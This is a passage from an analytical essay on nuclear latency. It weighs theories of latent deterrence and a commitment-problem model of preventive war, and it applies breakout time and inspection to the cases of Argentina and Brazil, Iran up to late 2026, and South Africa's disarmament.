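The idea that unbuilt weapons might keep the peace dates from the start of nuclear diplomacy. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, traces it to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its drafters knew that no international authority could defend its plants against the country where they stood. They relied on spreading the plants among countries, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants and would not be at a disadvantage.

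Jonathan Schell, a writer who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, developed the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed "weaponless deterrence", in which the nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. He argued that an aggressor would still face annihilation, only somewhat later, and that governments would learn to look further ahead, as experienced chess players resign several moves before checkmate. The danger of accidental nuclear war would fall because no state would have a warhead ready to use. After the Cold War, other writers called such a system "virtual nuclear arsenals". Michael Mazarr, one of its main advocates, thought in 1997 that it had enormous potential but conceded that the concept was still too undeveloped for a final verdict.

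Schelling had raised the main objection in 1962, more than twenty years before Schell's book. He wrote that a nation might consider preventive war if it thought its opponent might rush to rearm and gain a decisive lead. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued similarly in 1997 that states would hurry to arm for fear that a rival who armed first would exploit its brief superiority.

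The objection is that two rivals without nuclear weapons, each able to build some in a few months, would both have a reason to start building in a crisis. Whichever finished first would have a short monopoly, during which it could threaten the other or destroy its plants. Each would also interpret the other's precautions as the start of a race. Deployed weapons that can survive an attack do not create this pressure, because neither side gains much by moving first. Waltz opposed disarmament and thought nuclear weapons had kept the peace, but this argument does not depend on those views.

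The strength of the pressure depends on how much a head start would help. If both countries had many hidden plants, a lead of a few weeks would not let either disarm the other. If one country could destroy the other's plants with its first few bombs, even a lead of a few days might be decisive.

Fuhrmann objects that this debate was about an imaginary world without nuclear weapons, so it is of little help in understanding latent states in a world where nine countries have them. An unarmed state that rushed to build a bomb today would gain a handful of weapons, while the United States and Russia have thousands. Similarly, Ford argues that a new nuclear power would hardly have changed the balance during the Cold War, when the superpowers had more than 60,000 warheads between them. He thinks latency has become more important because the two countries have since cut their arsenals. He also doubts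 that Schell's system would be stable once no country had nuclear weapons.

But the race could still happen between neighbours. Pakistan became more determined to arm when it thought that India had brought nuclear weapons to South Asia. Argentina and Brazil, also rivals with sensitive nuclear plants in the 1980s, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear material. Two pairs of states cannot prove much, especially since India and Pakistan had fought several wars and Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other in the twentieth century. Still, the South American case shows that rivals with latent capability can avoid a race if they allow mutual inspections.

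### Whether being closer to a bomb helps

Tristan Volpe, a political scientist, argues in *Atomic Leverage* (2017) and the book *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a state gets the most leverage from a moderate amount of latency. A state that has barely begun cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, although everyone believes its promise not to. As it advances, the threat becomes more convincing and the promise less so. Once it can make fissile material and turn it into a weapon, others think the bomb is inevitable and see no point in rewarding restraint. Volpe's "sweet spot" is the stage in between, where others believe both the threat and the promise.

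If Volpe is right, a latent state becomes less able to reassure others as its capability grows, however sincere it is. An advanced state could in theory make a promise convincing by accepting much stricter limits, but Volpe thinks a government that has already produced fissile material would have to give up too much.

Fuhrmann disagrees and expects a state closer to the bomb to have more influence in general. He distinguishes partial latency, meaning laboratory work that yields far less than one weapon's worth of material, from full latency, which requires a pilot or commercial plant that could supply at least one weapon. He thinks a fully latent state can still reassure others by complying with the treaty and avoiding weapons work. Japan is his most useful example, since it has tonnes of separated plutonium but few foreign governments believe it is racing to a bomb. But Japan might also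 fit Volpe's account if the turning point comes when a state can weaponize its material, because Japan has not mastered all the technology for that.

Volpe and Fuhrmann are partly discussing different uses of latency. Volpe is mainly interested in compellence, the use of a threat to extract something new from another state, especially a great power. To get it, the latent state must give something up and show that it will not take it back. Fuhrmann is mainly interested in deterrence, where the state asks only that others leave it alone. Other states can more easily believe that a satisfied state will stay as it is than that an ambitious one will keep its side of a bargain.

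Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) studied event data on American diplomacy and found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states that openly operated laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants. This fits Volpe's claim that modest latency is advantageous. It does not show that the United States felt reassured, because the overtures may have come from worry. Whitlark and Mehta suggested in 2019 that the United States may be trying to win these states over to keep them from building a weapon.

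### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Tkach built their 2015 dataset partly to test whether latency deters. They examined 69 countries that had operated a research reactor and recorded 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants, requiring at least two independent sources for each. They found that latent states were less likely to be the targets of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, but they called the evidence preliminary.

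Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). Using a different design, they found no significant connection between latency and being the target of a violent dispute. Latent states were more likely than others to face American economic sanctions. They were also more likely to start disputes themselves, which Fuhrmann and Tkach had not reliably found. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

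For neighbours, the result on starting disputes matters at least as much as the one on deterrence. If latent states start more disputes because they feel protected, they hold back from building weapons but are less restrained in other ways. However, the result could also arise because quarrelsome states are more likely to want a nuclear option.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. The standard data on militarized disputes include trivial events, such as the Russian flight into Japanese airspace in 2006. Fuhrmann's theory predicts that latency deters only when the stakes are high, so the deterrent effect should be clearest in violent disputes. Taken at face value, the two results are the opposite of what he predicts, because the effect appears when all militarized disputes are counted and disappears when only violent ones are.

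Cause and effect are also hard to separate. States with dangerous rivals are more likely to build sensitive plants, so they may be attacked more often for reasons unrelated to the plants, and a simple comparison would hide any deterrent effect. But many latent states are rich or have strong allies, which would make latency look more useful than it is. There are also few cases, since only 22 countries, including the recognised nuclear powers, had plants in operation at the peak in 1987.

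Fuhrmann's explanation is that earlier studies mixed two kinds of programme. A restrained programme should deter, while a state racing for the bomb should attract opposition and perhaps an attack, so averaging the two could easily show no effect. It is hard to decide which programmes were restrained. Historians know how Sweden's turned out, but foreign governments had to guess at the time, and deterrence depends on what they believed.

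Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, tries to separate cause from correlation with a design-based approach, which broadly means choosing comparisons that resemble an experiment. He examines what changes when a country first becomes latent, looking at fatal military disputes, international crises, other states' foreign policies and the number of American troops an ally hosts. Elsewhere in the book, he uses twenty case studies to find out what leaders thought.

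In a summary of his results for The Page 99 Test (2024), a blog about new books, he reports that latency is associated with fewer international crises, better relations with adversaries, a lower risk that adversaries will get nuclear weapons, and stronger American commitments to allies. It can also lead to war and arms races, especially when others think the state is racing for a bomb. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that May, likewise reports that adversaries tend to adopt more favourable policies towards states with restrained programmes. He expects the benefits to be small and inconsistent even in good conditions.

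This is better evidence than the earlier studies, because it concerns the serious conflicts that latency is supposed to prevent and separates restrained programmes from the rest. It still doesn't prove that restraint reassures anybody. A government may be friendlier to a latent neighbour because it trusts the neighbour to stay unarmed or because it fears what the neighbour could become, and both would look the same in the statistics. Henry Kissinger predicted in 2012 that Iran's latent capability would lead many neighbours to move closer to Tehran, though not because they would trust Iran.

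In August 2026, *War on the Rocks* asked Fuhrmann to revisit an article from the previous year. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) kept his three conditions for latent deterrence: the means to make fissile material, the ability to reassure others, and high stakes. He still thought Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were particularly well placed to meet them, since everyone knows they could build a bomb quickly and few people think they are doing so.

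All three countries are American allies, however, so they are poor tests of the theory. An attack serious enough to make a German or Dutch threat to arm believable would also bring in NATO, which already has nuclear weapons, so latency would add much only if the alliance failed. And if neighbours are not worried about a German bomb, the reason may be the alliance, or Germany's British and Dutch partners in Urenco, rather than any incentive that latency gives Germany.

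Iran is a harder test because it has no such ally. It had enrichment plants and much at stake, but its enemies did not believe its promises. Mehta and Whitlark predicted in 2017 that latency was more likely to harm Iran's security than improve it, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

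## Whether others would have time to respond to a change of course

The attack on Iran came before Iran had built a weapon. A government that distrusts a latent state can safely wait only if it expects to notice an attempt to build a bomb and stop it in time. If it does, it can tolerate the state without knowing its intentions. The first serious plan for controlling nuclear energy relied on this idea.

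### The warning that a seized plant would give

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee, chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed a world agency that would own all uranium, all fissile material and every plant that could make material for a bomb.

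Acheson's committee saw little hope in letting nations run their own plants, promise not to make bombs, and submit to inspection. Under the consultants' plan, no nation would have a lawful reason to hold such a plant, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called taking one over "a clear signal of warlike intent". Other nations could then respond by seizing the plants on their own soil and arming too. The plan's safety depended on their having time to do this before the first nation built a bomb.

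Nobody knew how long that would be. The plan relied partly on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with something that makes it hard to use in a weapon. Within two weeks of publication the public was asking how much safety this gave, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called its leading scientists together. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release, gave their warning against counting on denaturing for a year's delay. Acheson's committee also considered a nation with the industry, scientists and uranium to build a bomb within five years. It thought that sharing American knowledge might shorten this by as much as a year, but it seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could move so fast. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three and a half years later, with help from its spies.

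The plan would also have given some countries more time to respond than others. The consultants pointed out that American plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, which would leave it in a favourable position if the plan broke down. The Soviet government could see that a country with no plants and no practical experience would be at a disadvantage. Bernard Baruch, who presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, added punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, because he thought a warning was useless if nobody had to act on it. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the loss of the veto was one of its main objections.

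### Why a rival's future strength can cause a war now

The 1946 plan assumed that nations would wait for the signal. The political scientist James Fearon gave a reason they might not in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why governments fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer was the commitment problem, which can lead a state to attack a rising rival even if it does not expect the rival ever to attack it. The state attacks because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival can drive a harder bargain.

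Fearon's historical example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing power would let it push harder in the Balkans against Austria, Germany's ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in order to avoid a war, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have little reason to keep the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

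The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real states. Two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in each period, such as a year's control of a disputed region. Each side values a benefit in the next period at d times the same benefit now. One side is established, and its rival could arm. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole benefit for good, and each side loses c once. The established side would win with probability p1 now, and with a lower probability p2 once its rival has armed.

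A benefit of 1 in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − d). Fighting now is therefore worth p1/(1 − d) − c to the established side, and fighting after the rival has armed is worth p2/(1 − d) − c. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands. Once armed, it will ask for as much as it can get without a war, which leaves the established side with only p2/(1 − d) − c. It cannot bind itself now to ask for less. The most it can do to keep the peace is to hand over the entire benefit in the current period, which is worth 1. The established side therefore prefers war now if

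p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d[p2/(1 − d) − c]

and this simplifies to

p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d)(1 + c(1 − d)).

Let d be 0.9, c be 1, p1 be 0.7 and p2 be 0.3. The left side is 0.43 and the right side is 0.11, so the established side attacks. War now is worth 6 to it, while waiting is worth 2.8. Both sides would do better with a permanent split of 0.7 to 0.3, which would be worth 7 to the established side and 3 to the rising side, compared with 6 and 2 from a war. The rising side would agree to that split today, but it would have no reason to honour it after arming.

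The established side would still narrowly prefer war if arming cut its chance of winning only from 0.7 to 0.65. Doubling the losses from war, c, also has little effect, raising the right side only from 0.11 to 0.12. The speed of the shift matters much more. If the same fall from 0.7 to 0.3 happened in ten equal steps, one in each period, the established side would never prefer war, because the rising side could compensate it at each step. A nuclear programme may advance slowly, but much of its military effect arrives with the first few weapons.

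Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found this pattern in several kinds of conflict. War follows when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. His condition also allows for a rival that demands less than the one in Fearon's model. If the armed side took only what it could expect from a war, which is 6 in the example, the established side would keep 4 of the 10. Waiting would then be worth 4.6 to the established side, and it would still attack because war is worth 6 to it.

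### What detection adds

Suppose the established side has probability q of detecting the arming and undoing it without loss. Its position is still worth 6 if it succeeds and 2 if it fails. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × [6q + 2(1 − q)], or 2.8 + 3.6q. This reaches 6 only when q is about 0.89, so a system that caught three attempts out of four would not keep the peace.

The figure of 0.89 depends on the armed side driving the hardest possible bargain. If the rising side, armed or not, would take only what it could win by fighting, a q of about 0.39 would be enough. A neighbour with some reason to expect moderate demands from a latent state can therefore accept weaker inspection.

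The assumption that undoing the attempt costs nothing is just as important. If undoing it cost the established side more than about 0.44, less than half the cost of a war, even certain detection would not make that side wait. Inspection reassures a neighbour much more when the neighbour can act on what the inspectors find with little loss to itself.

A longer breakout time gives inspectors more chances to notice. If a state needed a year to produce the material for a bomb, inspectors with a 17 per cent chance of noticing in any one month would have an 89 per cent chance of noticing during the year. If it needed only a month, they would need an 89 per cent chance of noticing in that month to do as well. This slightly overstates the advantage of a long breakout time, because a discovery in the eleventh month may leave too little time to respond.

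### Breakout time as a practical test

Breakout time must be longer than the time others need to detect the attempt, decide what to do and make their response take effect.

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within a month. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it is useful in a bomb. These goals apply to declared material. A hidden plant might escape notice for much longer, and an estimate of breakout time that counts only declared plants would then be wrong.

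Deciding how to respond to a violation can take longer than detecting it. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in June 2025 but reported this to the United Nations Security Council only in September 2026. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, the board postponed the referral three times in between. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, since Russia and China voted against it and can veto any sanctions. Baruch had proposed in 1946 that the veto not apply in such cases.

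Sanctions may take years to work, if they work at all, while aircraft already in the region can strike within a day. As breakout time shrinks, governments lose their mildest options first. If breakout would take a year, they might take a month to detect the attempt and three to agree on a response, and still have eight for pressure to work. If it would take a week, they can do little except use force, and they may decide to use it before any attempt has begun.

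Warning time helps only governments that are willing to act. Foreign governments had years of warning about North Korea, but it still tested a weapon in 2006. Fearon points out that the established side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept a stronger rival's demands, the rival would gain nothing by arming and an early attack would be unnecessary. Governments often say they will never let a particular country have nuclear weapons, but that country has to judge whether they will still mean it when the time comes.

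Breakout time is a cautious measure of how long a state would need to get a weapon, because it leaves out the work of building the device. But that work can take place in small workshops that inspectors have no routine reason to visit, so enrichment may be the last good chance to notice a move toward a weapon.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment plants but made it easier for each other to notice a change of course. Both had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they regarded as discriminatory. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did so in 1987, after its navy had developed centrifuges in secret and without international inspection. Over the next few years their presidents toured each other's enrichment plants with their scientists. In 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil closed a shaft that the military had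 dug, apparently for a nuclear test. That November he and President Carlos Menem of Argentina jointly renounced nuclear explosives.

Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC, in 1991, and each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. An agreement that December brought in the IAEA. The mutual inspections were well established by the time Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Brazil still enriches uranium for its power reactors and plans to use enriched fuel in a submarine.

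The arrangement does well on the practical test. The plants of the early 1990s were small, so either country would have needed a long time to make enough material for a bomb. Each country's plants were checked by specialists from the other, which had most to lose. If the inspectors found something wrong, they would tell their own government directly, and it could respond without waiting for the Security Council, for example by expanding its own enrichment. Expelling the inspectors would also be an unmistakable warning, much like the one the consultants of 1946 hoped the seizure of a plant would give.

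It is less clear how much the inspections contributed to the peace. Argentina and Brazil had settled their main quarrel, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979. Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new civilian presidents wanted to bring their own armed forces' nuclear projects under control. In terms of the model, the two countries had little left to divide, so a shift in power would have mattered less. The inspections may have worked because the rivalry was already fading.

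Still, the inspections have spared each country from having to rely on the other's good intentions, which improved relations alone could not do, and they have lasted through many changes of government on both sides, including periods when the presidents disliked each other. But in 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges in full, saying it had to protect its technology, and it has resisted the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives. Few governments were alarmed, probably more because of Brazil's relations with its neighbours than because of what the inspectors could see.

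### The year that the 2015 agreement bought Iran's rivals

Governments made breakout time an explicit goal in the case of Iran. In 2015 American officials estimated that Iran, with about 19,000 centrifuges and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon in two to three months. The July 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, including the United States, aimed to lengthen that time to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

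Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use and sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. It also poured concrete into the core of an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium. The agreement fairly closely matches Fearon's earlier point that a rising state may have good reason to give up some of the sources of its new strength, since this can save it from attack.

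The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also limited the time others would need to respond. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the dispute could last no more than 24 days. If another party decided that Iran was seriously in breach, it could restore United Nations sanctions in about two months, and no one could veto this. A breakout time of one year was long enough for all these steps and left some months for the sanctions to hurt or for an attack.

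Critics objected that the one-year breakout time would not last. The main limits on enrichment were to end after ten to fifteen years, and President Barack Obama conceded in 2015 that by then Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero. Supporters replied that a decade of close inspection was worth having and that the alternative was a short breakout time immediately. Both sides were right about the terms, but they disagreed about whether others would use the decade to settle the quarrel. This was never tested, because the United States, the agreement's most important party, withdrew in less than three years.

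President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year. It began to exceed them in July 2019, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which needs only a little more enrichment to become weapon-grade. Because Iran had kept its engineers and stored its centrifuges, it took only a few years to pass the point it had reached in 2015.

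| Period | Breakout time, by American estimates | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the 2015 agreement | Two to three months | Declared plants |
| Under the agreement, 2016 to 2018 | At least a year | Declared plants, centrifuge workshops and, on request, other sites |
| Mid-2024 | One or two weeks | Declared plants, with less access elsewhere |
| May 2025 | Probably less than a week | The same |
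| Since June 2025 | No reliable estimate | The Bushehr power station |

### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been asking about since 2018. The board did not claim that Iran was then building a weapon, and American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that it was not. On the day of the board's finding, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) recounts that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and nobody from the agency has ever seen it.

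Israel, and then the United States, destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants in a twelve-day campaign. Trump said the programme was "obliterated". On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump has said this second war was meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. A ceasefire followed in April.

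The IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026, described in the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, gives the best account of what the outside world can still see. Before June 2025 the agency inspected sites in Iran almost every day. It can no longer verify the state or location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which by its own measure would be enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. It has also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

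Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in the autumn of 2026 that there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants. If Iran has no working centrifuges, its breakout time is much longer than it was in May 2025. But enriching 60 per cent material to weapons grade takes only a small plant, and the agency does not know the condition or even the exact location of the plant at Isfahan. The strikes may have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they have also greatly reduced the chance that anyone would notice a breakout. In the model, a neighbour with less information has to assume a lower q, which makes waiting less attractive.

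Talks have not restored the inspections. Under a draft memorandum that American officials read to journalists in June 2026, Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without ending them permanently (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The deal soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it will not open the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and its other conditions are met. At the start of December Trump was waiting until January to decide on further action (IBTimes UK, *Trump Delays Iran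 Decision to January*).

### How much Iran can prove

People who favour agreements like that of 2015 can point out that nobody bombed Iran while its breakout time was a year. Iran's uranium was in Russia, inspectors had wide access, and a government that suspected cheating would have had time to try something milder than an attack. Israel's government opposed the agreement throughout but struck the plants only after the breakout time had fallen to a week. The commitment model would predict this sequence.

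It is not strong proof, because other things also changed. During 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that was Iran's main means of retaliation, and that October it destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Attacking Iran became less dangerous and more likely to succeed, for reasons unrelated to enrichment. A short breakout time also does not bring an attack by itself. Japan's breakout time is close to zero, and no government has threatened its plants. The difference is that Iran and Israel are enemies, with a great deal in dispute, while Japan has an ally that would defend it.

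The American withdrawal in 2018 is harder to fit into the model, in which only the rising side is tempted to break the bargain, because here the established side broke it. Iran had handed over its uranium and taken apart its centrifuges in return for sanctions relief that a later president could cancel with a signature. The agreement had a careful procedure for responding to an Iranian breach, but if the United States broke it, Iran's only recourse was to start enriching again. When Iran did so to press for the benefits it had lost, it shortened its breakout time and made its enemies more inclined to attack.

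Iran's response to the withdrawal brought a short breakout time forward to 2021. Defenders of the withdrawal argue that Iran would have reached one anyway when the limits expired, with more money and better centrifuges. That may be true of the 2030s, but the agreement had set aside the years in between for negotiation.

Iran's latency did not deter the attack, although its leaders had hinted for years that they might change their policy if attacked. Fuhrmann's theory can account for this, since Iran's enemies did not believe in its restraint. An explanation less favorable to the theory is that a threat to build a bomb later does little to deter an enemy who thinks it can first destroy the means of building one. Iran has still not built a bomb, as far as anyone outside knows, so its enemies have not yet faced the consequence that latent deterrence relies on.

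The damage to inspection may outlast the dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach just before the 2025 strikes, and the war of 2026 also followed one of its findings. Iran now says that its enemies use the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. The United States added to this suspicion in November 2026, when it offered $20 million for information about Iranian nuclear work, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had to assure Iran that his staff would protect what they learned. The finding probably did not cause the first attack, which Israel had prepared long before. But other latent states will notice the sequence, and some may conclude that openness to inspectors gives their neighbours a list of targets as well as time to respond.

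The draft memorandum of June 2026 would have left the weakness of the 2015 nuclear deal in place. Diluting the uranium would have given Iran's enemies more time to respond, because Iran would have needed months of work to reverse it, but the United States could have reversed its waiver of sanctions in a day.

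## South Africa and whether the option itself can be given up

South Africa gave up much more than Iran did under the 2015 agreement. It is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then taken them apart. It also closed the plant that made the uranium for them, destroyed the drawings and opened its sites to inspectors. If a state can give up the option of building nuclear weapons along with the weapons, one would expect South Africa to have done so.

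### Six weapons and part of a seventh

Accounts conflict on when the programme began. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, De Klerk (1993) dated the decision to build a "limited nuclear deterrent capability" to 1974. He was president from 1989 to 1994 and had earlier been the minister responsible for the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that enriched the uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' annotated chronology, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, cites a 1983 American intelligence report that dated the start to 1973. Stumpf (1995), who ran the corporation and directed the dismantlement, placed the weapons decision later, after a programme to develop nuclear explosives for civil engineering.

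The programme's start date makes the official reason for the bomb harder to believe. De Klerk cited the Soviet threat in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola, but by his own account the Cuban build-up began in 1975 and only "reinforced" an existing view that South Africa needed a deterrent. The war in Angola therefore cannot have started the programme, though it may have kept the work going.

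In 1977 foreign governments discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Nuclear Museum quotes an American official who was "99 percent certain" of the site's purpose. South Africa cancelled the test under pressure, and in November the United Nations Security Council imposed an arms embargo. Armscor, the state arms company, then took over the weapons work, and the enrichment plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978.

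The government's strategy for the weapons had three phases. It would first deny that they existed. If the situation in the region became serious, it would confidentially tell the United States or another major power about them, hoping to persuade that power to intervene. It would reveal them publicly only after that. De Klerk said that South Africa never intended to use the weapons. It planned seven, which it considered the minimum for a test and a credible deterrent afterwards, and had finished six when the programme ended.

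In late 1989 De Klerk's government decided to close the enrichment plant. Early in 1990 it ordered the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor to dismantle the weapons, melt down and store the uranium, and decontaminate Armscor's buildings. South Africa was to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after this work, and it joined on 10 July 1991. The government said nothing in public about the weapons until De Klerk's speech on 24 March 1993.

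### Why South Africa stopped

De Klerk said a nuclear deterrent had become superfluous and was an obstacle to better relations with the rest of the world. The Cold War was ending, and in December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola had signed an agreement under which 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola and Namibia would become independent. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, adds in its profile that South Africa was isolated from the global economy and stood to gain more by giving up the weapons than by keeping them.

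Others suspect the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a free election. De Klerk denied this, but The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* doubts that the security services shared his reasoning.

The timing cannot show whether South Africa disarmed mainly for fear of an ANC bomb, because the peace in Angola, the Soviet retreat from Eastern Europe and the opening to the ANC all came within about fourteen months. What the government did with the remains of the programme is better evidence. According to South African History Online, it destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, which people later explained as an attempt to stop any successor from reconstructing the technology. That fits a fear of the ANC. But the government kept the uranium. De Klerk described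 the nuclear material in 1993 as "an important asset", and a year later it passed to Nelson Mandela's government. A cabinet that mainly feared an ANC bomb would have tried to get the uranium out of the country. The fear may explain some of the haste and secrecy, but it does not explain the government's most important choice, to keep the uranium.

The motives matter to other states because they imply different conditions for a reversal. If South Africa disarmed because the war in Angola had ended, a new threat could revive its interest in the bomb. If it disarmed to rejoin the world economy, it would have to be willing to lose its place there again before rearming. And if disarmament was only a way to deny the ANC a weapon, an ANC government might have been expected to want one, but it did not. Parliament passed a law against weapons of mass destruction in 1993, and in 2019, under the ANC,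 South Africa ratified the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. The National Interest attributes the ANC's position to cost, since the party had no interest in paying for weapons that deterred nobody.

South Africa's wish to end its international isolation has held up best as an explanation for its nuclear renunciation. The rewards came quickly, as De Klerk pointed out. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, and South Africa returned to the IAEA's annual conference after twelve years away. Solingen's theory about trade and nuclear restraint fits South Africa in 1990 better than it fits Sweden, because De Klerk was trying to end sanctions. The theory also implies that South Africa's restraint is more likely to last while its economy remains open.

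### How inspectors checked weapons that no longer existed

When IAEA inspectors first arrived in November 1991, South Africa had admitted only to having nuclear material and plants. The inspectors had to establish whether its declaration was correct and complete. Inspectors check correctness by measuring what a state has listed. Checking completeness is much harder, because they have to show that nothing is missing. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American national laboratory PNNL, uses South Africa to teach this distinction and describes the task as constructing a nuclear history.

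*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how the inspectors compared the plants' operating records with the accounts of nuclear material for the same period and analysed the material itself. The work took months and depended on South African officials to open closed plants and find old records.

The records could be tested because enrichment does not create or destroy uranium-235. The amount that entered the plant in natural uranium must equal the amount that left in the enriched product and the waste, plus any losses. If the waste contains less uranium-235 than the records imply, the plant may have made more enriched uranium than the state has declared.

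Small errors matter in this sum. At a hypothetical plant with 100 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimated uranium-235 content would put the balance out by 10 kilograms. That is two-fifths of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon, so even honest and complete records can leave some doubt about a small number of weapons.

In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found nothing to suggest that the declaration was incomplete. But Iraq had just been caught running a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty, and some governments still suspected that South Africa was hiding enriched uranium. De Klerk complained that the press reports were becoming a campaign and were hurting nuclear exports. The CIA briefing *South Africa* (1993), written the day after his speech, described the disclosure as an attempt to end foreign and domestic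 scrutiny.

The treaty had not required South Africa to say anything about its past, but the country's silence made the first round of inspections less convincing. Although inspectors could account for the uranium, anyone who suspected that South Africa had built a bomb would still wonder where it was.

After the speech the agency added nuclear weapons experts to its team and asked them to assess the weapons programme and how it had ended. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) notes that South Africa invited the inspectors to every site connected with the programme. In 1993 they watched workers seal the two test shafts in the Kalahari. The agency had never had such a task before, according to NonProArchive's *South Africa* (2023). That September the agency reported no sign that the programme had continued or that any material was missing from the declaration.

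South Africa told the inspectors that it had already destroyed the weapon components, drawings and software, so they could not compare finished parts with the designs or be certain that nobody had kept a copy. The government had appointed W. L. Mouton, a professor of nuclear physics, to check that every gram of material was accounted for and that all the hardware and design information was gone. He was an independent auditor, but the government he was auditing had chosen him, and the public did not know about the audit.

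Destroying the papers made the programme harder to restart and its end harder to verify. Inviting inspectors in first would have avoided the verification problem, but it would also have shown weapon designs to an international body meant to stop such knowledge from spreading. Any state that dismantles an arsenal will face this dilemma. A small team of inspectors from states that already have nuclear weapons could perhaps watch the destruction without learning much.

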